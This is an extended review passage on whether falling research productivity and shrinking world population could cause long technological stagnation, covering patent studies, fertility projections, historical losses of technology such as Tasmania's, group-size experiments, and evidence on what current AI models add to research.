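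Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to measure ideas and try to separate how research leads to patents from how patents relate to growth. Their data cover all US firms that patent and, according to Jerry Coughter's summary of the study, link Census business records to patents, research spending, payroll and sales from 1977 to 2021.

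The average firm obtained about 50% more patents per dollar of research than in 1977, according to Asterisk. The data vary too much to establish that the ratio rose, but they rule out a fall as large as Bloom and colleagues report. "Breakthrough" patents per dollar tripled. These are patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. But the stock market value of the average patent declined, judging by how much a firm's share price moves when it receives one.

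Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at turning ideas into growth. But Fort and colleagues found a fairly steady relationship between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labour productivity. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* had reported a similar decline using output instead of labour productivity.

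The study does not identify the cause. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, suggests several possible causes. Ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, and established firms may be using political connections to hold back competitors. Slower growth of the labour force may also have reduced the number of new businesses. Governments could address the first two without advanced AI. The third would get worse if the population shrank, so a slowdown could support the stagnation argument even if it was not caused by research becoming harder.

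Fort and colleagues cast doubt on one explanation of the slowdown, but their results are compatible with a β well above zero. Bloom and colleagues ask how many researchers it takes to improve technology by a constant percentage each year, whereas Fort and colleagues ask how many patents a given amount of research yields. If productivity growth depends on growth in patents, a firm that obtains the same number every year will eventually gain little from them. To keep its productivity growing, the firm needs more patents each year and, if the number of patents per dollar stays the same, must spend more on research each year.

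Patent counts can be misleading because firms can change how readily they patent their inventions. Comparing the wording of patents helps filter out trivial ones, but it does not measure how much an invention raises output.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) challenge Bloom and colleagues without relying on patents. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, they used Census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the effect of a firm's research on its own productivity had risen sharply. They infer that research now becomes obsolete faster, and find evidence of growing technological rivalry. If firms' advances quickly cancel the value of their rivals' advances, research can be profitable for each firm and still do little for the economy. Bloom and colleagues mention a related possibility, that established firms now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position.

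Growiec, McAdam and Mućk found that patents per unit of research labour rose by about 1% a year between 1968 and 2019, and that researchers and equipment are poor substitutes for each other. In their view, the equipment needed to find ideas is the scarce input. Society can build more of it, but research still gets more expensive if each advance takes more equipment than the last.

### Unmeasured progress, delays and new fields

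Official statistics may miss much of what recent research has achieved. Search engines, maps and encyclopedias are free to use, so they count toward measured economic output mainly through advertising, and many talented people work on such products. MacAskill answers that economists who tried to correct for this could explain only a small part of the slowdown. He also argues that older statistics missed even more, including most of the value of the telephone, radio, television, running water, and electric light, which was brighter and safer than earlier lighting.

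Nobody has measured all these benefits on a common scale, so the comparison remains a judgment. But only an enormous error would overturn the basic finding. If true growth today were twice the official rate and the figures for the 1930s were correct, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold. Errors matter more for β. If true growth had been twice the measured rate throughout, research productivity would have fallen just as much, but β would drop from 3.4 to 1.7. A given yearly increase in the number of researchers would then sustain twice as much growth in the long run.

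Delays are another concern, since a discovery may take decades to affect output. But a constant delay makes little difference when research effort grows steadily. Comparing today's growth with the research of twenty years ago, and growth in the 1930s with the research of the 1910s, gives roughly the same decline. Only a lengthening delay would distort the trend. If the delay had grown by twenty years since the 1930s, it would account for a factor of about 2.4 out of the 41-fold decline.

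A more serious difficulty is that even if research gets harder within each field, a new field can provide easy discoveries. Cancer research became more productive before it became less so, and overall US research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when computers spread through the economy. Bloom and colleagues reply that the national figures already include the benefits of new fields. US research productivity still fell 41-fold over the period they studied, which included the arrival of semiconductors and the internet.

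Their reply covers the fields that opened up during those decades, but a future field could be more important. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) argues that even a full understanding of what caused the scientific and industrial revolutions would not tell us what might cause the next leap. He adds that small errors in a growth model become large over very long periods. Both points count against treating β as a constant for the next thousand years, though they give no reason to expect a leap at any particular time.

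### Harder research and slower growth

Falling research productivity does not by itself slow growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, even though research productivity has fallen for as far back as the estimates reach, because research effort kept rising. A Progress Forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, points out that growth has accelerated over most of history, which suggests that people's ability to find ideas generally improved faster than ideas became harder to find.

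If research effort stayed constant, research productivity would also fall more slowly than the past 5% a year, because research gets harder as technology advances, and technology would be advancing more slowly. In Jones's model, growth with a constant number of researchers would still be about 0.25% after a century. Projecting the 5% annual fall forward would wrongly imply that growth drops from 1.5% to below 0.01% over that time.

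Bloom and colleagues think slower growth in research effort may already have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity since the early 2000s. Research employment is still growing, and how long that can continue depends partly on the size of the future population.

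## Population projections and the chance of long decline

In Jones's growth model, a falling population ends technological progress only if the decline never stops. The stagnation argument therefore depends on how far birth rates drop and how long they stay low. The leading projections agree that world population will peak this century and then start to fall, but they differ widely about the centuries after that.

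### How demographers build a projection

Most demographers project populations with the cohort-component method. They begin with the number of men and women of each age in a country and move forward in steps of, for example, five years. At each step they age everyone by five years, subtract the deaths expected at each age, multiply the number of women in each age group by that group's birth rate to get the number of babies, and adjust for migration.

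The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if she had children at a given year's birth rate for each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. The figure is above two because some children die before adulthood and slightly more boys than girls are born.

A country's population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below 2.1 children per woman if earlier high birth rates have left it with many young adults. Projections for the next few decades are fairly dependable because many of the future parents are already alive. By the end of the century, however, most of the world's population will be people who have not yet been born, according to Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*.

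Population projections for later centuries depend more on the assumed fertility rate than on anything else. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, found that raising eventual life expectancy from 100 to 120 years changed projected world population far less than plausible differences in fertility did. Most of the extra years come after people have had their children, so longer lives raise the population once, while low fertility makes each generation smaller than the one before. Leaving out migration changes the projected world total in 2100 by only about 0.12%.

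### Projections to 2100

The United Nations' latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In the central projection, summarized in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the population reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, expects an earlier and lower population peak. Its best-known forecast is Vollset, Goren and colleagues' *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (2020), which projects fertility below replacement in 183 of them by 2100 (Taipei Times, 2020).

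In their August 2026 paper *Terra Incognita*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an even earlier peak. Aris (2026) describes the paper in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

| Projection | Peak year | Peak size | Population in 2100 | Fertility in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (2024) | Mid-2080s | 10.3 billion | 10.2 billion | About 1.8 |
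| Vollset and colleagues (2020) | 2064 | 9.7 billion | 8.8 billion | About 1.7 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | About 2056 | 9 billion | – | – |

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, which they put at about 2.2 births per woman because child mortality is higher in poor countries. The UN expects this to happen about two decades from now.

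The UN also expects fertility to recover partway in countries where it is now very low. Pielke explains in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* that the recovery would come from greater equality for women and better opportunities for young people and families. Fernández-Villaverde objects that this rebound "does not make a lot of sense".

Recent data favour the lower projections. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. According to *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026), fertility has fallen further in many countries that were already below replacement a decade ago. South Korea's fertility rate has risen for two years in a row, but only to around 0.8.

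### Ten generations of decline

Economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears of the University of Texas at Austin report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026) that the 115 richest countries together have a fertility rate of 1.5.

If the whole world had a fertility rate of 1.5, each generation would be 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71, times the size of the last. After ten generations, the population would be (1.5/2.1)^10, or about 3.5%, of its starting size, so 10 billion people would become roughly 350 million. At 30 years per generation, this would take about 300 years. The table repeats the calculation for other fertility rates.

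| Children per woman | Where the rate is found | Yearly decline | 10 billion people after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Mexico | 0.5% | 2.1 billion |
| 1.66 | United States in 2020 | 0.8% | 950 million |
| 1.5 | The 115 richest countries | 1.1% | 350 million |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 1.8% | 37 million |
| 1.0 | China | 2.4% | 6 million |

The declines of 0.5% and 1% a year in Jones's calculations correspond to fertility rates of roughly 1.8 and 1.5. The results are sensitive to small changes. If replacement were 2.05, as it might be in a world where very few children die, a fertility rate of 1.5 would leave 440 million people instead of 350 million.

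Full projections show a slower fall than simple arithmetic does, because fertility takes decades to reach its long-run level and people live longer. At a fertility rate of 1.2, the simple arithmetic has the population falling from 10 billion in 2100 to 1 billion in the 2220s. Spears and colleagues project that it would reach 1 billion around 2340, but then halve again within 40 years. The population would also be very old, with about three people over 65 for every two of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019.

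Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), extended four widely used population scenarios to 2300. In the central one, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls to about 4.2 billion, according to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). The other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. The highest figure is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300. In a preprint of the work, *Humanity after the peak* (2026), KC stresses that even the lowest paths "are not extinction scenarios".

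Geruso and Spears (2023) nevertheless worry that a population could become small enough to be wiped out by a threat that a larger one would survive.

A recovery in birth rates would end the decline, but its timing would permanently affect the population's size. Spears and colleagues find that the population settles at around 8 billion if fertility starts returning to replacement in 2125. If the recovery starts in 2175, the population could settle at 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had been.

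### Whether low fertility can last

Annual fertility rates can mislead, because they drop when women postpone having children, even if those women eventually have just as many. Geruso and Spears therefore rely on completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year had over their lifetimes.

Completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 countries with good records and has not since returned to 2.1 in any of them, according to a passage quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics. Spears and colleagues counted 27 such countries among women born since 1950, and none had returned even to 2.

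The United States is a partial exception. *The US Has One of the Highest Fertility Rates Among Peer Countries* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) shows that completed fertility there fell to about 2.0 for women born in the 1950s and rose to about 2.2 for those born in the early 1970s. In *The Demographic Dead End* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies counts three long periods of below-replacement fertility in American history, so the country has recovered twice. The institute, which wants higher birth rates, adds that the current period is already longer than the others and has reached lower rates. Fertility can therefore recover from slightly below replacement, but there is no recorded case of lasting recovery from well below it.

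However, the data on women born since 1950 span only about one generation, because most women born after the late 1970s are still too young to count as having completed their families. The data give good reason to doubt a quick recovery, but much less reason to rule one out over ten generations.

Government policy has not yet brought about a lasting recovery in fertility. When Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, annual births rose briefly, but the number of children women had over their lifetimes did not change. Singapore has committed nearly 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 budget year, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

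Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied 236 countries and found that the country-specific fertility trend was downward in 219 and had levelled off in none. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they blame modernity itself, which "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap". They argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1, a conjecture they offer because the usual explanations do not fit the pattern. If they are right, a fertility rate of exactly 2.1, and therefore a stable population, would be a coincidence.

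### High-fertility groups

The strongest objection to the prediction of endless decline is that some groups still have many children. If those children also have large families, the group's share of the population grows until the total population starts to grow again.

Suppose 1% of people belong to a community whose women have 3.15 children on average, while everyone else has 1.5. If all children stay in their parents' group, the community grows by half each generation and the rest of the population shrinks by 29%. World population falls for six generations, to about a quarter of its starting size, and then rises. After ten generations, the community makes up 94% of the total.

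But some children leave. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that if nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

Here F is the size of each generation relative to its parents' generation, and p is the share of children who keep their parents' habits. In the example, F is 1.5, so the community shrinks if more than a third of its children leave.

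Even a high-fertility group that attracts outsiders can fail to reverse population decline. Arenberg and colleagues describe a world in which women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. The group keeps 80% of its children and gains 25% of everyone else's, yet the total population still shrinks, though only by about 1.3% per generation. If the group kept 85% of its children, the population would grow.

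Members of high-fertility groups may also adopt the majority's habits without leaving their group. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries and in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence. Among both religious and nonreligious American women, completed fertility fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

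This evidence concerns large groups, but the objection requires only one small group that retains its children and keeps its birth rate high. The usual candidate is the Amish, a Christian community in North America that shuns much modern technology. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, recalled that more than 90% of Amish children stay. At 90% retention, a group grows if its women have more than about 2.33 children each on average. Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group meeting their condition may yet arise. They show that a reversal is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely.

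In simulations by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa (2025), the population grew over ten generations when they divided people by religion but shrank when they divided people by race. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) criticizes the comparison because the religious version uses completed fertility, which reflects higher birth rates from earlier decades, while the racial version uses annual rates from 2023. The religious version also assumes larger differences between groups. Part of the contrast could still be real, since the low average for a broad racial category can hide a small community with very large families.

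Hanson expects such groups to do well but doubts that they would rescue innovation. He used to mock science fiction set centuries ahead in which technology has barely advanced and large, successful groups resist innovation. In his Overcoming Bias post, he conceded that he had been wrong to mock it. If the groups with the most children avoid higher education and new technology, the population could recover while the number of researchers keeps falling.

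The children who leave complicate this prediction, because they could become researchers. If women in the community had 3.15 children each and 90% of those children stayed, those who left and their descendants would eventually make up about 19% of the population and grow in number as fast as the community. Innovation would then recover too, after a long delay, unless the community suppressed it or almost nobody left.

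### Doubts about long-range forecasts

Expert opinion on future population has changed repeatedly within a few decades. According to *Dimensions of global population projections* (2010), a 2001 article in Nature put the chance of a population peak before 2100 at 80 to 90%. The UN's estimate was about 30% in the mid-2010s and is now 80%. In 2004 the UN projected that the population would stabilize at about 9 billion by 2300, because it assumed that fertility would end up close to replacement.

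In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner says he became sceptical of population forecasts after the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warnings of overpopulation proved wrong, but he can think of no logical reason why today's pessimists are mistaken. He also thinks AI could change family life so much that nobody can predict birth rates. His doubt about AI's effects matters less for the stagnation argument, which concerns a world without advanced AI.

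Statistical forecasts that try to measure the uncertainty produce very wide ranges. Population Connection describes one by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that ranges from 2 to 26 billion people in 2300, with a median of 7.5 billion. Despite this range, they put the chance that world fertility will be below replacement in that year at 90%. By their figures, the population is likely to decline but unlikely to fall close to zero within three centuries.

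Spears and colleagues attach no probabilities to their projections. They calculate what would happen if fertility followed a given path, and they do not try to predict how people would respond to generations of decline. They also cannot use this method to determine how well a very small population would function or which skills it might lose.

### Researchers in a shrinking population

Population projections do not estimate how many people will do research. A smaller population can be better educated, and IIASA's *Human capital growth persists with upcoming population decline* describes a measure that combines population size with schooling. But this measure covers the productive capacity of the whole population and does not count researchers.

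If the number of researchers stayed at today's level of roughly 10 million while the population fell from 10 billion to 350 million, about 3% of people would work in research. A society could plausibly manage that, and technology would keep improving slowly. After another 300 years of the same decline, 12 million people would be left, and nearly all of them, including children, would have to work in research to maintain 10 million researchers.

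## Historical and laboratory evidence of stalled or lost technology

Evidence on how a stagnant society would fare over centuries, and on how technology is lost, comes from regions that stalled in the past, small populations cut off from the rest of the world, and experiments in which groups learn a skill and pass it on. Growth models and population projections are of little help with these questions, and Jones's model does not allow for technology to be lost.

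For most of history, slow progress was normal. According to What We Owe The Future, world population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1700, doubling about every 1,700 years. Better farming mostly increased population rather than incomes, so this figure roughly indicates how slowly technology advanced. A premodern society that stalled was returning to near the usual pace, whereas a modern one would be dropping from growth of about 2% a year.

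### Three slowdowns

From the eighth century, scholars in Baghdad and other Muslim cities led the world in several sciences. In the ninth century, al-Kindi wrote the first known account of how to break codes with statistics. Historians disagree about when this lead ended. Some think science there slowed only after the twelfth century, or hardly slowed at all. MacAskill, who reviews the dispute in the notes to What We Owe The Future, thinks a marked slowdown clearly began sometime between 1200 and 1400.

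The economist Eric Chaney found that science made up a falling share of Islamic books in the medieval era. That alone is weak evidence of a decline in science, since the share would also fall if people wrote more books on other subjects. The political scientist Ahmet Kuru compares the Muslim world with Europe. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the biggest Muslim libraries held hundreds of thousands of books, while the biggest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 books, while European presses printed about a billion.

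Kuru's figures show Europe pulling ahead, but that could have happened even if Muslim societies had lost nothing. Much of their science also survived elsewhere, because translators had been turning Arabic works into Latin since the Middle Ages. When Muslim countries industrialized, they drew heavily on technology developed in Europe.

The fall of the western Roman Empire in the fifth century is a clearer case of decline. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants from AD 1 to 200 and did not exceed that number until the 1930s, but a capital's population is a poor measure of technology. Rome grew so large because an empire of at least four million square kilometres supplied it, and it shrank when the empire broke up. Some skills did disappear. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel for about three centuries. But the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, and medieval Europeans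 surpassed Roman technology in many fields long before Rome regained its population.

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had movable type, gunpowder weapons, paper money and ships that navigated by compass. In a 2002 survey, the sociologist Jack Goldstone called such bursts of growth "efflorescences". The main Song inventions survived the Mongol conquest that ended the dynasty. China's population grew from roughly 100 million under the Song to about 300 million by 1800, without an industrial revolution. Those five centuries look more like slow growth than decline, and industrial technology eventually arrived from abroad.

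The strength of these early bursts is hard to judge because income records are so poor. The historian Ian Morris estimated substantial growth in income per person in ancient Greece, but MacAskill thinks Morris's figures are much too high.

A sudden fall in population did not always set technology back. The Black Death killed at least a quarter of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet European wages more than doubled over the next hundred years. Some economic historians think the plague sped up later growth, because scarce labour gave employers a reason to invest and innovate. The plague is weaker evidence about a decline that continues for ten generations, since Europe's population eventually recovered.

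### Kremer's isolated regions

The economist Michael Kremer compared populations of different sizes that had developed separately for a very long time. At the end of the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas, which flooded land bridges and separated the peoples of five regions: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the mainland. Larger regions could feed more people, so they should have advanced faster if more people produce more ideas.

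In a 1993 paper, Kremer compared the technology of long-separated landmasses around 1500, before Europeans had brought them all back into contact. Their ranking by technology matched their ranking by size. Eurasia and Africa came first, with iron tools, gunpowder and ocean-going ships. The Americas had cities and intensive farming, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians did so with fewer kinds of tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

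If size made no difference, the five regions would fall into this order by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. MacAskill adds that they did not start out equal, because only Mesopotamia already had agriculture in 10,000 BC, but he thinks the gaps widened afterwards.

Kremer's comparison mainly supports the claim that small populations advance slowly. It provides less evidence about whether a large population that shrinks will lose knowledge. It also suggests that a plateau could last a long time, since people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were still far from industrial technology. MacAskill notes that nobody knows whether they would have reached it on their own.

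### Tasmania's lost tools

Tasmania became an island between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Its people made bone tools before the separation and for several thousand years afterwards, then stopped around 4,000 years ago. They also seem to have stopped eating fish. Fish were the second most important food, after seals, at one site occupied between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. Yet Tasmanians reacted with disgust when Captain Cook's crew offered them fresh fish in 1777.

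The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) attributed the loss of technology in Tasmania to the small number of people Tasmanians could learn from. *Model 9*, a tutorial on his idea, gives the example of fishhooks, which are hard to make. If only a few people can make them, the skill disappears when those few die or fail to teach it. In a large population, others carry on the skill.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners happen to do better. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and the next generation copies that person. Average skill changes in each generation by

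Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill declines if N, the number of people who learn from one another, is smaller than e^(α/β − ε), where α is the average loss in copying, β measures how much the copies vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. If α is seven times β, about 620 people are enough to maintain the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is ten times β, about 12,400 people are needed.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the facts. Bone points are the only type of artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. If the population had been too small to maintain difficult skills,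 it would probably have lost those first.

Vaesen and colleagues also argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or copy whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears. A group that loses its best net fishers can also keep using nets and either practise more or accept 90 fish a day instead of 100.

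Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people usually learn from their parents first and later copy anyone who is clearly better. If they copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, so skill changes more slowly but the critical population size stays the same. They add that losing part of a skill can make the rest worthless, as when a bow has no working string. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so their reply does not explain why the canoes outlasted the bone points.

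The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland offer a better-documented case. In the nineteenth century they lost their kayaks, fish spears and bows, which they customarily buried with their owners. For more than 40 years they remembered these tools but did not know how to make them. They relearned how from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s.

Comparisons across societies disagree on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues count eight adequate tests, of which two found that they do, one among 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found the same among 40 farming and herding groups, even after accounting for the risk of running out of food.

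Read and Andersson (2019) conclude in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* that all the data on hunter-gatherers link complex tools to such risks and not to population size. They suspect that complex culture leads to dense populations more than the reverse. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the studies that found no link to population size reuse similar data. They also say a census is the wrong measure, because neighbouring groups learn from each other.

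Specialization might explain why the link appears among farmers. A larger society can support full-time smiths and carpenters, who have more time to master difficult work. If so, a shrinking society could lose skills because it can no longer support specialists, even if Henrich is wrong about how people learn.

### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the group size. Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known one in 2013. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched a demonstration and then drew arrowheads or fishing nets in a 15-round computer game. Arrowheads were easy to make but earned little, whereas nets could earn more but were harder to get right.

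The best tools came from the groups of 8 and 16. The table shows how often a group had lost the harder skill by the last round. The figures come from *Derex et al. reply* (Derex 2014), and the number of groups was calculated from its probabilities.

| Group size | Groups in which nobody made nets | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 | 42% | 41% |
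| 8 | 2 of 12 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 3% |

The last column assumes that each player has an 80% chance of making only arrowheads, whatever the others do, so the chance that nobody in a group of N players makes nets is 0.8^N. Derex estimated the 80% in response to *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014), which had reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse.

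The observed shares are close to those expected by chance. Large groups kept the skill mostly because they had more members who might keep it. Individual players were somewhat more likely to make nets in larger groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that having more members protects a group against losing a skill, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that belonging to a large group makes each person more skilled.

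Other teams have found benefits from larger groups. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a benefit among 80 participants solving jigsaw puzzles. In an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, described in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, people learned tasks such as tying complex knots from either one predecessor or five, and those with five did markedly better.

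Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in an experiment with paper planes, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. The experiment had 543 students and eight "generations". Most students built a single plane after studying those of one, two or four students from the previous generation. Flight distance rose by 1.21 metres over the eight generations when students saw one earlier plane, but did not clearly improve when they saw two or four. Students who worked alone, building eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres.

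Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to keep in mind, since students who saw more planes copied them less accurately. The students also could not skip the bad planes, whereas participants in the knot-tying and fishing-net experiments could see scores and choose whom to copy. A large population may therefore help only if people can tell who is worth learning from. In modern societies, exams, reviews and markets help people judge this, though imperfectly.

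### From small groups to billions

Henrich's equation gives some idea of what the small cases imply for a large population. It uses the logarithm of N, which falls much more slowly than N itself. Ten generations at 1.5 children per woman would reduce 10 billion people to 350 million, but ln N would fall only from 23.0 to 19.7. If everyone learned from everyone else, only the skills that are hardest to copy would be at risk.

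For many modern skills, though, N is the few thousand people who practise them. If a group of 3,000 engineering specialists shrank in the same proportion, about 105 would remain, and ln N would fall from 8.0 to 4.7. Society could train more people for an essential trade, but not for every trade at once.

People have kept complex societies going with far fewer than 350 million members. MacAskill puts the world's population in 2500 BC at about 80 million. He credits Matthew van der Merwe with the objection that a six-year-old can be healthy at 20 kilograms, but an adult whose weight dropped that low would die. Similarly, a society built for billions may depend on factories and supply networks that a few hundred million people cannot run.

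Written records are the main reason to expect modern knowledge to last longer than the Tasmanians' knowledge of how to make bone points. *What We Owe The Future* counts at least 230,000 libraries just in the few countries that have no defence alliance with a nuclear power. Physical objects can also help. Henrich and colleagues describe a Tongan weaving technique that died out after European contact, which weavers have begun to reconstruct from a tattered museum piece. But the Polar Inuit could not build a kayak even though they knew what one looked like, and a manual cannot replace all the practical experience of a chip factory's workers. Experiments cannot settle how much knowledge would survive, because their generations are so short. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, for example, each generation lasted 25 minutes.

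### A world without an outside

Baghdad, Rome and China all had neighbours who preserved or improved on their knowledge, but in a worldwide plateau there would be no outside society to do this. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill accepts that a single country could end stagnation by restarting technological progress, and that one probably would if the world contained many different societies. He worries that the world is coming to share one culture. If that culture became hostile to science or lost interest in it, there might be no country left to restart progress. A world government could increase that risk.

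MacAskill gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when no country let people buy an untested vaccine on the open market. But governments did differ in how much testing they required, and Russia approved its own vaccine in August 2020, before the large trials that other countries waited for. He also writes in his notes that countries are moving towards Western values at different speeds, so some are drifting further apart, although he expects them to converge if the trend continues.

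Some historical and experimental work supports the idea that uniformity slows progress. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that the fall of Rome helped Europe in the long run because it left the continent divided among competing states. In the computer model described in *Divide and conquer*, a population of fixed size made the most cultural progress when it was partly divided. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports an experiment in which players had to develop a virtual remedy for a virus. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work did not produce the most complex remedies. Closely connected people tend to settle on the same approach early and stop exploring others.

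For stagnation to last thousands of years, every society would have to remain uninterested in progress, or unable to achieve it, throughout. Preventing any society from dissenting for that long would be difficult, especially with technology that had stopped improving. A long decline in population would similarly require families to stay small in every society.

But a dissenting society would also need enough people. In Jones's model with a λ of 1, a country with 1% of the world's researchers would advance at 1% of the speed. It could advance faster by putting a much larger share of its people into research. A society of 10 million people growing by 1% a year would take about 460 years to reach a billion. MacAskill points out that population growth would bring no economic reward for centuries, so people would need some other reason to have large families. A dissenting society might find it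 quicker to build the advanced AI that everyone else had given up.

MacAskill expects stagnation to end eventually. He thinks advanced AI could make a set of values last forever, but a stagnant world would by definition lack advanced AI. Its cultures would therefore keep changing, and he expects one that restarts growth to emerge over many thousands of years.

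## Evidence on whether escaping stagnation requires more advanced AI

The stagnation argument depends on two claims, that advanced AI would restore growth and that nothing else would, including existing AI. These claims need different evidence, because a society that could escape stagnation by building advanced AI might also be able to escape it by other means.

### What current AI adds to research

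Current AI already makes discoveries. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped solve long-open mathematical problems. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

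Models do less well at the whole of a researcher's job. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, gave them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% in the October round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

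Epoch also tested directly whether AI models can invent new techniques. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to come up with a machine learning technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

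These results are compatible with the discoveries. An open problem in mathematics is already stated, and anyone competent can check a proof, whereas Epoch's tasks required the models to choose what was worth trying. Jones (2026) makes a similar distinction in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

Productivity statistics do not yet show a clear effect from AI. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate, so output per hour rose by about 0.9% during the quarter. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annualized rate of 0.3%. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is an ordinary rate for the US economy, and the quarterly release gave no causes.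 AI could still have had an effect, since nobody knows what growth would have been without it.

Economic growth may stay near its usual rate for some time even as AI improves. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. The blog suggests that the great inventions of the past 150 years may all have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%. If so, AI could do a great deal to prevent stagnation without causing a visible boom.

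### Bottleneck models

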